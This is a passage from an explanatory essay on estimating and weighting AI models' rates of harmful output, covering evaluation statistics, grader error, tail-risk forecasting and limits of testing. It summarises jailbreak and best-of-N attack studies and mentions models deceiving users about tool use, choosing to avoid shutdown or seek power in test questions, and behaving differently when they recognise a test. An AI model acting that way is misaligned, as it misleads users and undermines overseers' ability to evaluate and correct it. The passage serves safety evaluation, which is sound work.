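Weighted by use, A's proportion is 0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.09 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.30, or about 0.0033. The same calculation for B gives 0.0041, so A seems slightly safer. If each type of request has a weight of one third, A's proportion is 0.10 and B's is 0.021, so B seems almost five times safer. The assistants behave the same in both calculations. The ranking reverses because adversarial requests, where A is much worse, have a weight of 1% in the first calculation and 33% in the second.

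The assistants also give harmful output to different people. In a million requests, A is expected to give about 3,270 harmful outputs, 3,000 of them to users who were trying to get one. B is expected to give 4,100, including 2,700 to people making ordinary requests. A company might reasonably prefer A for a service used mainly by children and B for one that attracts people looking for help with crimes.

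### Weighting by use

The main argument for weighting conditions by how often they occur in use is that the result predicts how many harmful outputs people will receive. This weighting also requires fewer decisions about which situations matter, because an assessor who draws requests at random from real use will draw common ones more often than rare ones.

One objection to these weights is that they depend on the users as well as the system. The same model would have different weighted proportions in a school and a computer security firm. Vetter holds that the proportion of cases in which a vase breaks should not depend on anything outside the vase, such as its packaging or how close it is to the edge of a table. On that view, a proportion weighted by use describes a model together with its users. It is still a good forecast for a particular service if the assessor names the service.

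OpenAI has published the most detailed tests of this approach. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations between users and an earlier ChatGPT model. They cut off each conversation after a randomly chosen user message and had a new model write the next answer. Another model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. After the new model's release, they graded its real conversations in the same way and compared the results with their predictions. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

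The simulation predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall between releases more accurately than OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real requests that had previously led models to misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of the cases where both methods applied. The challenging prompts did so in 54%, barely better than chance.

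The simulation compared less favourably with a simpler method, which assumes that a new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave the better estimate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no more accurate on average. Williams and colleagues think this is partly because GPT-5.4 is similar to its predecessor in many respects. Of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave the better estimate in 8. It therefore seems most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

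The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, they also ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, so that only the simulated tools and software around the model could be wrong. Most of the largest errors remained. With a perfect simulation of those tools and software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An assessor who copies only users' messages therefore doesn't fully reproduce the elicitation conditions.

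The sample also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, requests sent by other companies' software, and conversations from people who did not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Some people with harmful intentions may prefer temporary chats or refuse to share their data, so the sample may contain too few of their requests.

Outside researchers usually have no access to private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose participants agreed to publication in return for free use of a chatbot. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final answers for about 100,000 of these conversations, and used the rates of misbehaviour in those answers to predict the rates in real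 use. In 95% of cases, the prediction was within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to distinguish Assistant A from Assistant B.

The prediction errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour connected with long tasks in which a model uses tools than for other kinds of misbehaviour. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages, so they provided few conditions of this sort. For tasks with tools, OpenAI can draw on its own staff's work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The weights in that test reflect what people do at OpenAI, which may differ from what its customers do.

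A ranking can stay nearly the same when the conditions change. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often another model judged their answers to WildChat conversations misaligned. They compared this ranking with published scores from Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that generates fictional high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs among the 11 models they shared. One explanation is that models with fewer everyday failures also have fewer serious ones. Another, which Sheahan and Carroll consider more cautious, is that everyday failures largely determine the Petri scores too. If so, the agreement is little evidence about dangerous but rare output.

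### Weighting by attackers' attempts

An attacker who wants a poison recipe chooses the wording most likely to work and tries another if it fails, so an assessor concerned about attackers can give adversarial requests all the weight. The proportion of harmful responses is then 0.30 for Assistant A and 0.05 for Assistant B. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97% for A and 40% for B.

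OpenAI reports a measure of this kind for GPT-6 Astra. Its automated attackers talk to the model over several turns and adapt their strategy to its answers. When the attackers get *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The result depends on the attackers' skill as well as the number of attempts, and a better attacker may find weaknesses that these missed.

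Voudouris and colleagues criticise tests that consist of provoking a model into harmful output. They argue that such tests sample a tiny, adversarially selected region of the possible conditions, and can't distinguish behaviour that appears only under contrived provocation from behaviour that would also appear in other relevant circumstances. This is a strong objection to using the results as a general measure of how dangerous a model is. It is weaker if the assessor wants to know what attackers can obtain, since attackers contrive their provocations on purpose. The assessor should then describe the result as a disposition to give harmful output under the kind of attack tested.

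### Equal weights for each type

An assessor without data on how a system is used can list types of request and test an equal number of conditions for each, so that rare types still affect the result. The selection instructions in *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, specify exactly 20 unsafe triggers in each subcategory and favour variety over similar examples.

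Vetter gives a philosophical reason to vary the elicitation conditions. In her example, Ann always gets angry when someone shouts at her but never otherwise, while Betty sometimes gets angry when people shout at her, stare at her, ask her to wait, or don't bring the dessert she wanted. Even if both get angry in about the same proportion of all cases, Vetter thinks most people would call Betty more irascible, because more kinds of circumstance can make her angry and they are harder to avoid. She therefore suggests counting cases within a finite set chosen to be as varied as possible. On this view, a model that gives harmful output in response to many kinds of request is more disposed to do so than one with a single weakness, even if people often exploit that weakness.

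Equal weighting still requires someone to decide what counts as one type. Suppose the assessor of Assistants A and B divides ordinary requests into 100 topics, such as cooking and tax, leaves the other two types whole, and gives all 102 types equal weight. If the elicitation probability is the same for every ordinary topic, A's weighted proportion is about 0.0031 and B's is about 0.0035. A is ahead again, although the assessor used equal weights both times and changed only the list of types.

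The same problem affects benchmarks that give every item equal weight. Voudouris and colleagues compare using them to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea with whatever objects are available, including tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand. If five of eight such indicators react, the tea has a "temperature" of 62.5%. Hotter tea would set off more indicators, but a different collection would give a different figure for the same tea. They cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, over a quarter of which relied on items that were convenient to collect.

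### Weighting by severity

A simple count of harmful outputs gives an insult the same weight as a working recipe for a nerve agent, although a million insults might do less harm than one recipe. An assessor can correct for this by multiplying the share of each type of request by the damage a harmful answer to it would do.

Suppose a harmful answer to an adversarial request does 10 units of damage and any other harmful answer does 1. The expected damage per request is then about 0.030 for Assistant A and 0.0086 for Assistant B, so B now does better, although the shares of use have not changed. These figures are average damage. To convert them to weighted proportions of harmful outputs, the assessor divides the adjusted weights by their total, 1.09, which gives about 0.028 for A and 0.0079 for B.

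The factor of ten is invented, and a real assessor would have little evidence for choosing ten over a hundred. For the most severe harms, the result may depend almost entirely on that guess. Reporting separate proportions for insults and for nerve agents is usually clearer, and it lets readers use the figures even if they disagree about how much worse one is than the other.

### Errors in choosing conditions

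Testers often save the prompts that produced harmful output and build their next test from them. This can make a new model look much safer than an old one even when it isn't. For example, suppose two versions of a model each always give harmful output in 0.1% of conditions, measured by weight, and never in the rest, with no overlap between the two sets of failures. On a test made up entirely of the old version's failures, the old version gives harmful output every time and the new version never does, although both have the same 0.1% rate over all conditions.

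OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra has some of this bias. OpenAI instructed attacker models to write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models, and it says lower refusal rates from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on these prompts are therefore expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data. This helps check whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attackers, but the prompts were still originally written to defeat the older models.

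An assessor can detect the error by drawing new conditions according to a stated rule, without looking at any results, and retesting the old model under them. If the model's rate of harmful output falls sharply, the earlier set probably contained too many of its known failures. Voudouris and colleagues recommend defining the relevant features of the conditions before the test and independently of how the system performs.

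Assessors may still test some types of request more often than they occur in use. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting for the bias. For example, if an assessor sends Assistant A 1,000 requests of each type, about 302 of the 3,000 answers will be harmful, a raw rate of 0.10. Weighting the rate for each type by its share of use brings the overall rate back to 0.0033. To make this correction, the assessor must know how much the sample over-represents each type, and a folder of saved failures doesn't contain that information.

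Near-duplicate prompts give extra weight to whatever they have in common. If 40 of 100 prompts are minor variations on one request for a bomb, a model that has learned to refuse that request is safe on 40% of the test. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that over 45% of the prompts in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, are near-identical by a strict standard of similarity. An assessor can check for this error by grouping similar prompts, counting each group once, and seeing whether the score changes. *Chain of Risk* (2026), which combines prompts from seven public sources, removed near-duplicates so that repeated attack templates would not give some sources or styles too much influence.

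However, duplicates are not always a mistake. A request appears many times in a random sample of real conversations because many people make it. A single greeting makes up the whole conversation in 3% of Sheahan and Carroll's WildChat sample. Removing repeated greetings would make the set more varied but less like real use, so an assessor who weights by use should keep them.

A test may also contain conditions that no user would create, such as a request that states its criminal purpose several times in one sentence. A model may refuse that request because of those statements, yet answer the same request when it is worded more plainly. The model may also recognise such a prompt as a test and behave differently as a result. An assessor can check for this problem by comparing test prompts with real ones, or by rewriting the test prompts as a user would write them and seeing whether the answers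 change.

Even a perfect sample of current use can become out of date. Suppose the share of adversarial requests to Assistants A and B rises from 1% to 2%, while the other two types keep their relative sizes. A's weighted proportion rises from 0.0033 to about 0.0063, and B's only from 0.0041 to 0.0046. The ranking reverses once adversarial requests exceed about 1.3% of use, which could easily happen if someone published a jailbreak that works on A. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's lifetime than between successive models, though OpenAI's changes to system prompts may explain part of this. They suggest using the most recent conversations available, but caution that old conversations may be a poor guide when a new model comes with new tools, because people will use it in ways the old one did not allow.

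### Whether any weighting is neutral

If one system has a lower elicitation probability than another in every condition, its weighted proportion is lower under any weights. An assessor can then say which system is less disposed to produce harmful output without defending a choice of weights, although the size of the difference still depends on them. This does not apply to assistants A and B, because each has a lower elicitation probability than the other on some type of request.

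When neither system is better under all conditions, any weighting favours one of them. Weighting by use gives rare attacks little influence. The result depends on how the assessor divides up the types if the weights are equal, and on estimates of damage if they reflect severity. Vetter accepts that there may be no single best set of varied cases, and she quotes Manley and Wasserman's view that some vagueness is acceptable in claims about dispositions. She needs only that reasonable sets give roughly the same answer wherever people have firm intuitions, but a company choosing between A and B gets opposite answers from different reasonable sets.

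The assessor should therefore publish the elicitation probability for each type of request, not only the average, so that readers can apply their own weights, as they could with the table for A and B. The report should also state how the assessor found the conditions, which ones they excluded and why, the weights and the reasons for them, and the dates of the test and any usage data. If a modest change in the weights would reverse a comparison, the assessor should give the weight at which it reverses, such as the 1.3% share of adversarial requests for A and B.

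Researchers often omit even simpler information. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 records of papers that evaluate language models, mostly for what the models can do in fields such as medicine and law. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full stated when the researchers tested the model. Among full papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. *Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist for reporting such details, and recommends that journals enforce it and that funders require disclosure as a condition of grants.

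A developer that draws its conditions from private conversations can't publish them, but it can publish its sampling rule, its exclusions and the share of each type of conversation. It can also run the same model on a public collection such as WildChat and publish both sets of results. Outside researchers could then repeat the public test and see how far its results differ from the private ones.

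## Estimating the proportion from tests, including rare outputs

To estimate the weighted proportion *D*, an assessor first fixes the system under test, the grader, the conditions and their weights. The simplest method is then to draw conditions at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, sample one output under each, and use the share of harmful outputs as the estimate. Repeating the whole set of tests would usually give a slightly different share. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is √(*D*(1 − *D*)/*n*) for *n* independent tests. If *D* is 0.01 and the assessor runs 10,000 tests, the standard error is about 0.001, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.008 and 0.012.

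### Many conditions or many outputs

With a budget of 10,000 outputs, an assessor can try 10,000 conditions once each, or ten conditions 1,000 times each. Trying many conditions gives the better estimate of *D*, but repeating a few gives precise elicitation probabilities for each, which show what a persistent user could get from them.

Testing one answer per question can give very different results from sampling many answers, even for the same model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five openly available models 313 harmful questions, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B's answers were generated by always picking the highest-scoring fragment, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure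 rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The ranking of models also changed. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer questions harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but more after about 1,000 samples per question.

The 74% is the share of questions to which at least one answer in 10,000 from Llama-3.1-8B was harmful. For many of those questions the elicitation probability is tiny, so the figure does not mean that the model usually gives harmful answers.

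Testing one wording thousands of times also cannot show how often other wordings would produce harmful answers. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 0.0002 in the original wording and 0.45 in the worst of the 25 rewordings.

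### When no test produces harmful output

If none of 3,000 tests produces harmful output, the estimate of *D* is zero, and so is the standard error calculated from it. But a system with a low rate of harmful output could easily produce none in 3,000 tests. The assessor can instead calculate the highest rate at which that result would still be plausible.

If the true rate is *D*, the chance that *n* independent tests are all harmless is (1 − *D*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance is only 5%:

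> (1 − *D*)^3,000 = 0.05, so *D* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001

If *n* tests produce no harmful output, the 95% upper limit on the proportion is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. A single harmful output in 3,000 tests raises the limit from about 0.001 to about 0.0016, and three raise it to about 0.0026.

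The 95% means that if the rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no harmful outputs. The probability that the rate is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

When an assessor tests each type of request separately, types with few failures can contribute most of the uncertainty. Suppose the assessor sends 1,000 requests of each type to Assistant A, whose weighted proportion by use was 0.0033. If none of the ordinary requests leads to harmful output, the upper limit for that type is 0.003. Ordinary requests make up 90% of use, so they could add up to 0.0027 to the weighted proportion. The assessor therefore needs many more tests of ordinary requests, even though most of A's harmful outputs come from adversarial ones.

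### Dependent tests

The rule of three assumes independent tests. Suppose the 3,000 outputs come from 300 prompts sampled 10 times each. A model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again, so the tenth answer adds less information than the first.

The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how alike the answers to one prompt are. It equals the variance of the elicitation probabilities across conditions divided by *D*(1 − *D*). It is 0 if the elicitation probability is the same in every condition, because answers to the same prompt are then no more alike than answers to different prompts. It is 1 if the answers to each prompt are always all harmful or all harmless, as when a system always fails in a few conditions and never in the rest.

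To find how much the correlation costs, consider the average of *m* answers to one prompt. Its variance is the sum of *m* individual variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each ρ times as large as a variance, all divided by *m*². This comes to (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)/*m* times the variance of one answer. With independent answers it would be only 1/*m* times, so the number of tests shrinks, in effect, by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.5:

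> 3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 3,000 / 5.5 ≈ 545

The 3,000 outputs are worth about 545 independent tests, and the upper limit rises from 0.001 to 3/545, or about 0.0055.

This calculation is exact for the variance of an average but only approximate for a test without failures. Suppose the system gives harmful output half the time in a few conditions and never in the others, which makes ρ about 0.5. An exact calculation then gives a limit of 0.005, slightly below the approximate one.

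A test that finds no harmful outputs can't be used to estimate ρ, because every output has the same result. The assessor can take a value from an earlier test in which some outputs were harmful, or assume the worst case of 1. In the worst case, the 3,000 outputs count as only 300 tests, and the limit is about 0.01. Prompts can also depend on each other, for instance if they all follow one template. Even 3,000 different prompts may then count as far fewer independent tests.

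### Errors by the grader

When harmful output is rare, a grader with a low false positive rate can still flag far more harmless outputs than harmful ones. Suppose a system produces harmful output once in 100,000 times, and a grader catches 90% of harmful outputs but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million outputs, 10 are harmful, and the grader flags 9 of them along with about 1,000 harmless ones. The apparent rate is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the true rate, and fewer than 1 in 100 flags are correct.

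Even if a system never produced harmful output, the same grader would have about a 95% chance of wrongly flagging at least one output in 3,000 tests.

An assessor who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them:

> corrected rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (share of harmful outputs caught − false-positive rate)

With exact error rates, this returns the true rate of 0.00001. But if the assessor believes the false-positive rate is 0.0009 instead of 0.001, the corrected rate is 0.00012, twelve times too high. With a believed rate of 0.0011, the corrected rate is negative. Having experts read everything the grader flagged is usually better, and here that means reading about 1,009 outputs instead of a million.

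Rereading the flagged outputs does not recover the harmful ones the grader missed. If the grader catches 90% of harmful outputs, a limit of 0.001 rises to about 0.0011, and if it catches half, the limit rises to 0.002. An assessor can measure the share caught by giving the grader known harmful examples, but these may be easier to recognise than what the system would produce. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might produce harmful output that evades the grader altogether.

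### Measuring rare outputs with fewer samples

To measure a probability of 1 in 10,000 directly, an assessor needs tens of thousands of outputs from one prompt. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling, which draws outputs from an altered model that produces the rare result more often and then corrects for the alteration. They add a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse. They then weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of producing that exact answer, divided by the altered model's probability of producing it.

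Suppose half the altered model's answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimated proportion of harmful answers from the original model is then 0.5/5,000, or 0.0001. The altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. To ensure this, Angell and colleagues can mix the original model's probabilities into the altered model's.

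The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. However, 10,000 direct samples can only check probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, so they could not check the smallest estimates, some of which were as low as 5 in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models answering single questions without extended reasoning.

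In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) look for rare prompts rather than rare answers to one prompt. They draw a set of prompts, keep those with the most severe results, try variations whose results are at least as severe, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth in each of three rounds, and 20% of the final prompts reach the chosen level of severity, the estimated probability of reaching that level is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.0002.

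The method requires no access to a model's internals, and Eshra and colleagues used it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open models. They measured excessively long and repetitive answers and did not test for dangerous information. Their prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and changing that model changed the measured rates. They say the figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

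### Forecasting from the highest elicitation probabilities

A developer may test a thousand queries before releasing a model that will receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly researchers at Anthropic, try to predict failures at the larger scale even when none appears in the test. They start with each query's elicitation probability, *p*(*c*) in the formula for the weighted proportion. A test that records only refusals treats a query with a probability of 0.01 and one with a probability of 10^−12 alike. Measuring the probabilities shows which queries were most likely to elicit harmful output.

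They forecast three measures of the risk from *n* queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries. It corresponds roughly to the most effective jailbreak that anyone will try.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when each query produces a single output. It equals 1 minus the product of (1 − *p*) over all the queries, where *p* is each query's elicitation probability.

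Aggregate risk can be high even if the other two are low. System X had a 0.001 probability of harmful output in every condition, but about a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful output across 1,000 conditions.

All three depend on the highest elicitation probabilities, most of which will belong to queries outside the test. To estimate those probabilities, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. They take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Then they fit a straight line to these points and extend it to rarer queries.

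The line means that −log *p* for the top query in *n* shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. For example, suppose the elicitation probability is 10^−8 for the top query in 100 and 10^−4 for the top query in 1,000. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10^−2 for the top query in 10,000 and 10^−1 for the top query in 100,000. A developer could therefore see no failures in a test of 1,000 queries and still predict that someone will find an effective query after release.

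The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three families of distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel family, the relationship is a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect this family by analogy with training, where a model's errors shrink as a power of the amount of computation. They reason that trying more queries, like training, is a kind of search. This analogy makes the line plausible but doesn't prove it, so the main evidence for the method is its results.

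### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose ten questions about chemical weapons, explosives and drugs, such as sarin and nitroglycerin, and nine about biological agents, such as ricin and anthrax. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each question. The experiments tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The forecasts used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

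They compared the forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test and so depends more on typical queries than on extreme ones. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Average error, in powers of ten | Extrapolation from the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
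| Behaviour frequency, dangerous substances, 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances, 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The method is therefore often useful but occasionally very wrong, and a reader can't tell from a single forecast whether it is one of the very wrong ones. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make.

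Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The extrapolation underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the baseline did so in 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate it in about half, so the extrapolation tends to overestimate the risk.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, or of a key word within it, because this takes far less computation than sampling full answers. The same information in other words therefore did not count. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. This is closer to what an assessor wants to know, although an answer can contain the key word without giving usable instructions. The average error for worst-query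 risk was only 0.17. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but a later query did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

The rows on misaligned choices come from multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy important data elsewhere. The 100,000 conditions were system prompts for ordinary jobs in sales, medicine and other fields. The extrapolation also worked on these queries, none of which were adversarial, but a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it would do in a real task.

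### The assumption of a single distribution

The method assumes that test queries and queries after release are drawn independently from the same distribution. In the experiments this was true by design, because the same model wrote both sets from the same instructions. The largest "deployments" were only samples of up to 500,000 queries from those the researchers had already generated.

The forecast can be wrong if attacks or ordinary use change after testing. It can also be wrong if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even if the requests are identical. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release and updating the forecast as new queries arrive.

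The extrapolation can be wrong even when the distribution is stable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that some kinds of task may be too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear after release. Suppose one request in 5,000 uses an unusual and highly effective jailbreak. A test of 1,000 requests has about an 82% chance of containing none of them, while 100,000 requests after release will contain about 20. If the test contains none, the line is fitted only to the other requests, and the forecast may be far too low. The paper adds that the relationship must stay close to a straight line up to the scale of deployment, which it does not for several common distributions, including the normal distribution.

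Angell and colleagues later addressed some of these weaknesses by replacing the fixed sentence with an estimated probability of any harmful answer. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded questions to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This test is much easier than the original, because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first, and a random split puts rewordings of the same questions in both.

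*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) forecasts how attack success rises as attackers make more attempts at each harmful request, rather than as more queries arrive. It assumes that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large *N*, the share of requests still unanswered after *N* attempts falls roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α), where α describes how many requests have probabilities close to zero. If α is 0.5, a hundred times as many attempts leave a tenth as many requests unanswered. A Beta distribution implies that every request eventually succeeds, so the forecast will be too pessimistic if the system can never answer some of them.

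### Why testing alone cannot establish extremely low rates

Engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. The usual requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that testing cannot show that complex software meets such a requirement.

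Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini represent an observer with no prior opinion by giving every possible failure rate the same initial weight. The chance that the program will run for another *t* hours without failing is then:

> *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. The observer could give even odds of a billion hours without failure only after watching a billion already, which would take more than 100,000 years. By the same reasoning, after 3,000 harmless outputs, this observer should give only even odds that the next 3,000 will all be harmless.

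An observer who already thinks well of the program can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence then comes from that prior opinion. In one example, the program passes 1,000 hours of testing, and the observer then gives it a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have given it a 46% chance before the test began.

Correcting faults does not avoid the problem. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and correcting them improves the program less. A correction can also introduce a new fault, and ruling this out by testing requires another long run without failures. Retraining a language model to refuse a jailbreak raises the same difficulty, because it changes parameters that also affect the model's answers to other requests.

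### Appeals to other evidence

One reply is that computers have made testing much cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree. They say the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford, and they reject the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit. For a language model, showing a rate below one in a billion with 95% confidence would take about three billion independent outputs, all harmless. But with that many tests, doubts about the test itself matter more, including two that Littlewood and Strigini mention: whether the software that runs the tests is reliable, and whether the method of judging each result is. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless output in a million would flag about 3,000 of those outputs.

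Another reply is to cite the developer's record. If a method has produced a sufficiently safe system in all *n* attempts, an observer with no prior opinion should give the next attempt a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding. After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. The estimate also depends on the new system being similar to the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Similarity is especially doubtful for a language model with new abilities.

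Knowledge of the mechanism may provide stronger evidence. Engineers trust a bridge partly because they understand how its materials respond to load, so they know that if it holds ten tonnes, it will also hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software often lacks this continuity, since a small change in the input can produce a completely different result. Angell and colleagues' experiment with reworded questions suggests that language models have the same problem. A mathematical proof could cover untested inputs, but it might contain an error, and it applies to a formal description that may not match the real system and its surroundings.

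Elicitation probabilities weaken the argument in one respect, because they show how close a language model came to failing a test it passed. With an ordinary program, a tester usually can't tell this. Jones and colleagues use the probabilities to extrapolate to more queries than the test contained. Their method assumes a shape for the distribution of the rarest cases, so an assessor who relies on it for a rate of one in a billion needs a reason to trust that shape far outside the range in which anyone has checked it.

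Evidence about the mechanism may also let an assessor estimate the probability that a system has no faults of a certain kind, rather than a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini call this the probability of perfection. If it is 99%, the chance of ever seeing a failure of that kind is at most 1%, however long the system runs. A simple device that cuts a model off from the internet might be perfect in this sense, but a bare language model that picks from its full range of possible fragments cannot be, because every possible text has some chance of appearing.

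An assessor can combine all this evidence with the test results by stating a degree of confidence in each claim. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recommend treating such confidence formally, and expect expert judgement to remain important because safety claims are rarely certain. Even a small remaining doubt can account for most of the estimated risk. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that fewer than one in a million of a system's outputs are harmful. If the expert is wrong, the rate could be as high as 100%, so in the worst case the chance that the next output is harmful is just over 1%.

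Littlewood and Strigini also suggest designing the surrounding system so that safety does not depend on the software having an extremely low failure rate. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. If a model and a filter each failed on one request in 10,000, and their failures were independent, both would fail on one request in 100 million. But Littlewood and Strigini note that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. The assessor therefore has to measure how often the filter misses the model's harmful outputs, instead of multiplying the two rates.

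## Mapping how the rate changes with the conditions

Two models can have the same weighted proportion for different reasons. Suppose each gives harmful output in 1% of tests, one mainly when the user offers a good excuse and the other mainly when the prompt suggests that nobody is monitoring the system. The models would need different remedies, but their developers could not tell which from the 1% figure alone.

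Voudouris and colleagues deny that a percentage score on a set of test items measures a disposition at all. In their example, tea is given a "temperature" of 62.5% because that share of a set of makeshift indicators, such as chocolate that melts or a hand that flinches, reacted to it. Nobody has worked out which property of the tea causes these reactions or calibrated the indicators against it, so the score supports no prediction about hotter or colder tea. They see the same faults in a score of 62.5% on a set of maths problems. If the problems are a representative sample, the score estimates the proportion of similar problems that the system would solve, but it doesn't show whether the errors come from long numbers, many steps of reasoning or something else.

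### A function instead of a score

Engineers measure how fragile an object is by finding the force at which it breaks. Voudouris and colleagues want assessors to measure the dispositions of AI systems in a similar way, by finding this function:

> *p*(*v* | π, θ)

The probability of a behaviour *v* is a function of the relevant features of the situation (π) and the properties of the system that affect its response to them (θ). Finding this function requires only evidence that the chosen features cause the probability to change, not an explanation of what happens inside the system.

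The procedure has four steps:

1. Specify the system under test.
2. Form a hypothesis about which features of the situation affect the behaviour.
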